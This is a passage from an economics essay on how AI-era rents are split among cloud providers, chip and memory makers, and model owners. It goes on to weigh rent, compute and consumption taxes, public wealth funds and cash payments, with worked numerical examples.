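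About a third of the dollar ends up as profit for the three hardware companies, but only part of that profit is rent. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, separate rent from the normal return, which is the profit investors need to justify the risk. If the cloud company has invested $1.20 in chips and buildings and investors want 10 per cent a year, 12 of its 19 cents of profit are a normal return and 7 are rent.

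### When chips are short

Suppose a chip and its share of a data centre cost $35,500, last four years and are rented out for 7,000 hours a year. Power and upkeep cost 40 cents an hour. An owner who wants a 10 per cent return has to charge $2 an hour. Customers rent 2 million chips at that price and spend $4 million an hour. Then agents become more useful, and customers are willing to spend $8 million an hour in total.

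| Chips in service | Rental rate | Rent per chip-hour | Total rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $4.00 | $2.00 | $4 million |
| 3 million | $2.67 | $0.67 | $2 million |
| 4 million | $2.00 | None | None |
| 5 million | $1.60 | Loss of $0.40 | Loss of $2 million |

Until new chips arrive, owners collect $2 an hour above their costs. This rent attracts builders and disappears once there are 4 million chips. If builders overshoot, the hourly rate drops to $1.60. Owners then regret buying the chips but keep them running, because $1.60 more than covers the 40 cents for power and upkeep.

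The cloud company may not keep the $2 even during the shortage. If it expects the $4 rate to last a year, a chip it can install today is worth almost $13,000 more, and the chip maker can raise its price by that much. If a memory shortage keeps the chip maker from increasing production, the memory maker can raise its price too. And if chips are plentiful but few sites have a grid connection, the owners of those sites can charge more. The extra income tends to go to whoever controls the input whose supply is hardest to increase.

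### Margins and bottlenecks in 2026

Reported profit margins in 2026 rise along the supply chain from cloud providers to Nvidia, which designs their chips, and SK hynix, which makes memory. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46 billion, or 39 per cent, and Google Cloud made $11.1 billion on $30.7 billion, or 36 per cent (Haranas 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*). A year earlier their margins were about 35 and 24 per cent. Nvidia made $77.5 billion on sales of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October, or 67 per cent. SK hynix's margin reached 80 per cent (Nam 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*).

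These margins are only a rough guide to rent, because making memory chips takes much more capital than designing chips does. The change over the year is better evidence of rent. SK hynix's revenue more than quadrupled while its costs rose by about 63 per cent, so roughly nine-tenths of the extra revenue became operating profit. A normal return on factories would not rise that much in a year.

Competing with the big cloud companies takes a great deal of money. Amazon expects its capital investments to total $220 billion in 2026, mostly for AI data centres, up from $128 billion in 2025. Its free cash flow over the year to September was minus $42.4 billion, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Andy Jassy, the chief executive, said customers were taking up new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it. That seems to match the top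 row of the table, but if cloud companies keep investing on this scale, competition between them could eliminate the rent.

A rival chip maker needs a good design and suppliers with spare capacity to make it. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which may leave less capacity for competitors. Nvidia also expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from about 75 per cent to 71–72 per cent, possibly in part because memory has become more expensive. On the latest quarter's revenue, that fall would reduce gross profit by almost $4 billion.

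SK hynix's managers said in October that customers wanted more than twice as much memory as the company could supply and that its main products were effectively sold out through 2029 (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). The company plans to invest much more in 2027, but the managers warned that new factories add less supply than they used to, because high-bandwidth memory takes more resources to make and it is getting harder to raise output with finer circuits. Some customers are reportedly stretching their supply by using eight-layer memory stacks instead of twelve-layer ones.

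Memory makers have an incentive to exaggerate shortages, and past booms in memory have ended in busts. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand*, thinks long contracts are replacing this cycle for now. SK hynix has signed contracts with 14 customers, usually for five years, that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The contracts include deposits and an agreed price range. Some of the rent could therefore outlast the shortage, because customers may have to keep paying at least the minimum price.

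### Whether a fixed stock of chips keeps its rent

If nobody could build another chip, it might seem that the owners of existing ones would collect rent forever. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows that they might not. Take an economy where

contract reviews = A × √(compute × other inputs)

There are 100 units of compute, and clients want exactly 1,000 reviews. If A is 10, the reviews also take 100 units of other inputs. With this formula, compute and the other inputs each receive half of what clients spend, so compute earns 100. If better software raises A to 100, the same reviews take only 1 unit of other inputs, and compute earns 1 because chips are no longer scarce, even though there are as many as before.

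The result is different if there is a hard limit on how much work the chips can finish. Suppose 100 units of compute can do at most 1,000 reviews, whatever else the firm buys, and clients would want 1,500 at a price equal to cost. The price then rises until clients want only 1,000, and the owners of the chips keep the difference between price and cost. In Song's simulations, which use invented numbers, the rent on compute falls from 64 to almost nothing without the hard limit and rises from 446 to 607 with it.

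The first case assumes that clients want a fixed number of reviews. If they instead bought enough extra reviews to keep their total spending the same, compute would still earn its half. Spending by OpenAI's median researcher roughly quadrupled between August and November 2026, which suggests that some buyers still want much more. Better software also raises throughput, so a rent lasts only if demand keeps growing faster than chips and software together increase supply.

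### What the owner of a trained model can charge

Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, so difficulty in making copies doesn't protect its owner's income. Zhu treats the income from a model's file as a markup on the cost of compute, and the size of that markup depends on training costs and licences. If an hour of one copy's work costs $5 for compute and $4 for the licence, a glut of chips reduces only the $5.

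An owner can create scarcity by running fewer copies, as Hanson expected some families of copies to do. Suppose copies cost $5 an hour to run, and at a price of p dollars an hour firms buy 65 − p million copy-hours of contract review a year. If anyone can run the model, the price is $5 and firms buy 60 million hours. A family that controls every copy earns the most by charging $35. It sells 30 million hours and makes $30 on each, or $900 million a year. Human reviewers also benefit, because their wage ceiling rises from $5 to $35 an hour.

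Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find a similar pattern in a model of the whole economy. A monopoly developer charges more than competing developers would, so firms adopt AI more slowly and the wages of workers AI can replace fall less. Total output is also lower.

If a rival offers an equally good review for $9, the family has to match that price and makes at most $224 million. If training new models costs $500 million a year, a monopoly can afford it but two competing suppliers cannot, so such a market tends to have few sellers. A downloadable model that does the work as well pushes the price down to $5, which leaves nothing for training.

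Some companies can afford to give models away because they make their money elsewhere in the supply chain. Amazon released a downloadable model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Cheaper models can increase the demand for computing, which Amazon sells.

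How far Ergo limits the price of a better model depends on the cost of a failed attempt. Suppose an attempt by Ergo costs 20 cents and a failed task can be retried.

| Cost of checking each attempt | Cost of a finished task with Ergo | Most a buyer would pay per attempt for a model that passes 85 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because software does it | $0.31 | $0.26 |
| $15 of an engineer's time | $23.38 | $4.88 |

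Open models should therefore push prices down most in work that software can check. Where people must check the work, a developer can charge many times more for a model that fails less often. This might help explain why customers still buy closed models when similar open ones cost about 90 per cent less. The better model may also do some tasks that Ergo always fails, and competition from Ergo does not limit what its developer can charge for them.

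Application firms look easiest to compete with, because anyone can rent the same models, but reputation may protect some of them. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) simulated a market where AI agents bid for freelance work. When each agent could take many jobs at once, those with the best reputations took most of the work. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for equal shares to near 1 when one agent gets everything, was 0.70 with one type of job but 0.24 with 64 types. A trusted firm that runs copies could expand in the same way, since it never runs out of staff. But when agents could see the winning bids, they kept undercutting each other and spent less time improving their skills. Application firms would probably face similar pressure to cut prices where clients can easily compare them.

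### Households when labour's share is close to zero

Restrepo expects labour's share of income to approach zero even though average wages hold up. If average household income rose from $100,000 to $1 million while wages stayed at $60,000, for example, the labour share would fall from 60 per cent to 6 per cent. The effect on each household would depend on what it owns.

| What the household owns | Income before | Income after |
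|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| A tenth of the average holding | $64,000 | $154,000 |
| The average holding | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

The household that owns nothing can buy more copied work than before, because the work is cheaper. It may still become worse off, because it has to compete for land with households that are more than sixteen times as rich. Once people have all the copied work they want, Song's model gives

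share of land used = (1 − δ) × share of other purchasing power + δ × share of land owned

Here δ is the fraction of the remaining spending that goes to land. If δ is 0.2 and the incomes in the table exclude land, the household that owns nothing could at first use 48 per cent as much land as the average household, and afterwards about 5 per cent as much. If it owned an average plot, it could then use 25 per cent as much and rent out the rest.

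Landowners may also collect some of what people save on copied work. In Song's model, land rents rise if cheap copies reduce total spending on copied work, because people use the savings to bid for land. Rents fall if people buy so much more copied work that their total spending on it rises.

Governments would lose income along with workers. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise as a share of output:

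maximum revenue = s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

where s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when their pay after tax falls. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent of output when the labour share is 60 per cent, but less than 6 per cent when it is 6 per cent. American governments collect about 25 per cent. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, thinks AI could bring a change in public finance comparable to the arrival of the modern income tax, and notes that such changes have sometimes come late.

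### Taxing rent

In principle, rent is the best thing to tax, because by definition the owner would supply the asset even without the rent. If a site with a grid connection earns $1 million a year in rent and the state takes $900,000, the site is still there. Korinek and Lockwood list land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits, unique datasets and monopoly profits as possible sources.

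A cash-flow tax is one way to tax rent without reducing normal returns. It lets a company deduct its whole investment immediately, but not its interest payments. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent and a developer invests $100. The deduction saves it $50 in tax, so it puts in only $50 of its own money. If the project pays $110 a year later, the developer keeps $55, a 10 per cent return on its $50 and the same return it would earn without the tax. If the project pays $200, the developer keeps $100 and the state gets $100, as if the state owned half the project.

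This works only if the state also shares the losses, which is hard to arrange. A developer that fails may have no other profits to deduct the $100 from, so the state would have to send it $50.

Rent is also hard to distinguish from the reward for taking a risk. Ten developers might each spend $1 billion on training, with nine failing and the tenth earning $11 billion. The winner seems to have collected $10 billion in rent, but the ten together have made a return of only 10 per cent. If investors expect the state to take the $10 billion, they will not pay for the training.

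In Jackson and Kanik's model, a tax on the monopoly's profit cannot at first compensate replaced workers by itself, because their losses grow faster than the profit. The government would also have to tax the engineers and researchers who build AI, whose wages rise. Later the profit is large enough on its own. They also find that these engineers and researchers are better off after tax if the government caps the monopoly's price at the competitive level or taxes away all of its profit. But AI in their model has no fixed training cost, and a real developer that made no profit could not pay to train its next AI system.

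Nvidia's net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter would come to about $190 each if divided among roughly 340 million Americans. For now, even one of the most profitable companies in the supply chain earns far too little to replace people's wages. Much of the rent is also income that most governments cannot tax. For example, South Korea is in a much better position than Kenya to tax SK hynix.

### Taxing compute

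Data centres are large and easy to find, which makes it easier to tax compute than to tax rent. But a tax on compute gives builders a reason to make fewer chips. In the earlier example, customers spend $8 million an hour and rent 4 million chips at $2. Suppose the state charges 40 cents per chip-hour. At first the owners pay all of it, because the chips already exist. As chips wear out, owners replace them only if they can charge $2.40, and at that price the customers' $8 million rents about 3.3 million chips. The tax then raises $1.3 million an hour, but there are a sixth fewer chips to run copies on.

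Korinek and Lockwood would rather tax copied services when people buy them for their own use. Someone who pays a copy to plan a holiday would pay the tax, while a hospital that uses copies to schedule nurses would not. A constant tax on consumption takes the same share whether people spend their money now or later, so it does not discourage saving. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a flat consumption tax of 37.5 per cent could raise as much revenue as American governments now collect.

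Consumption taxes can only rise so far before people evade them or do more for themselves. Someone with a downloaded model, for example, could have a copy plan her holiday on her own computer and pay no tax on the service. Once consumption taxes reach their limit, Korinek and Lockwood find that a tax on capital is worthwhile if wealth is unequal. A low rate does little harm because it prevents only the investments that were barely worth making. The best rate is higher if the tax office cannot distinguish rent from normal returns, because part of the tax then falls on rent.

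The case for taxing compute is strongest in a more extreme future, where AI systems own most of the capital and reinvest what they earn for their own purposes. Consumption taxes don't collect anything from reinvested income, so the state has to take some of the capital. Suppose AI-owned capital starts at $100 and grows 20 per cent a year before tax. In the first year, a 4 per cent tax collects $4.80 and leaves $115.20 to grow, while a 10 per cent tax collects $12 and leaves $108. After about fifteen years, the 4 per cent tax collects more each year than the 10 per cent tax.

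In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest version, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at about 4 per cent. Changing one assumption about preferences, so that people are less willing to wait for higher consumption later, raises the best rate to about 11 per cent in one of their examples.

### Owning a share

Governments could also make sure everyone owns part of the AI economy before wages fall. A sovereign wealth fund could buy shares for the public, or a scheme that Korinek and Lockwood call Universal Basic Capital could spread ownership of AI companies among individuals. Companies could sign windfall clauses, which are voluntary promises to share exceptional profits.

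Korinek and Lockwood see these measures as insurance. In the invented economy, a public fund that owned 5 per cent of all capital would pay each household $2,000 a year today, and $47,000 in the economy that is ten times as rich. The fund pays out most if the labour share collapses, so nobody has to predict whether it will. The fund also collects a normal return without taxing anyone's investment.

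But somebody has to pay for the shares. If investors already expect a company to earn large rents, its share price includes them, and a fund that buys at that price can expect only a normal return. The fund also has to own the assets that earn the rent. Song finds that spreading the ownership of compute has no lasting effect on people's access to scarce goods if compute stops earning rent. If a government bought data centres in 2026, memory makers might collect most of the rent instead. A fund that held the whole stock market would avoid this problem but might hold less of the companies that gain most.

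Another problem with individual ownership is that people can sell what they own. Hanson wanted to let people exchange part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds, but he expected that some would fail to diversify and later demand that politicians fix their mistake. People have to make this exchange early, because a claim on a contract reviewer's future wages will not buy many shares once everyone knows that copies will do her job for $5 an hour.

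Spreading ownership of one kind of asset more evenly can make access to scarce goods more unequal. In one of Song's simulations, the people with the least purchasing power own the most land, so the two differences cancel out. Dividing the land equally leaves them poorer than everyone else. Anyone designing a scheme to share compute should therefore consider what else people own.

### Paying people cash

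Cash payments immediately help people who own nothing, and the government does not have to guess which company will collect the rent. It still has to raise the money through one of these taxes or from a public fund. Paying every household $60,000 a year would take 60 per cent of all income in the invented economy today, but only 6 per cent once that economy is ten times as rich. People who lose their jobs early may therefore need help while that help is still expensive to provide.

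In Korinek and Lockwood's model, everyone receives the same amount whether or not they work. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier research by Korinek and Juelfs, which found that the state should require work only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to do it, such as social contact or political stability. Otherwise, people are better off choosing freely.

The state could hand out copied work instead of cash, such as free legal advice for everyone. Song finds that cash of the same value is at least as good for the recipient, who can still buy the advice if she wants it. Free advice is cheaper only if the aim is to guarantee everyone a minimum amount of it. If copied work becomes very cheap, poor households are more likely to be short of housing, which free legal advice does little to provide.

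Landlords could take part of a tax-funded cash payment by raising rents. In Song's model, this happens only if recipients would spend more of an extra dollar on land than taxpayers would. For example, rents go up if recipients would spend 30 cents of that dollar on housing and taxpayers would spend 20, but stay the same if both would spend 20.

The most serious objection to relying on government payments is that a government can end them at the next budget. If the owners of AI companies gain as much political power as Thompson and colleagues fear, voters may be unable to restore them. Shares are harder to take away, though a government that those owners control could take them too.
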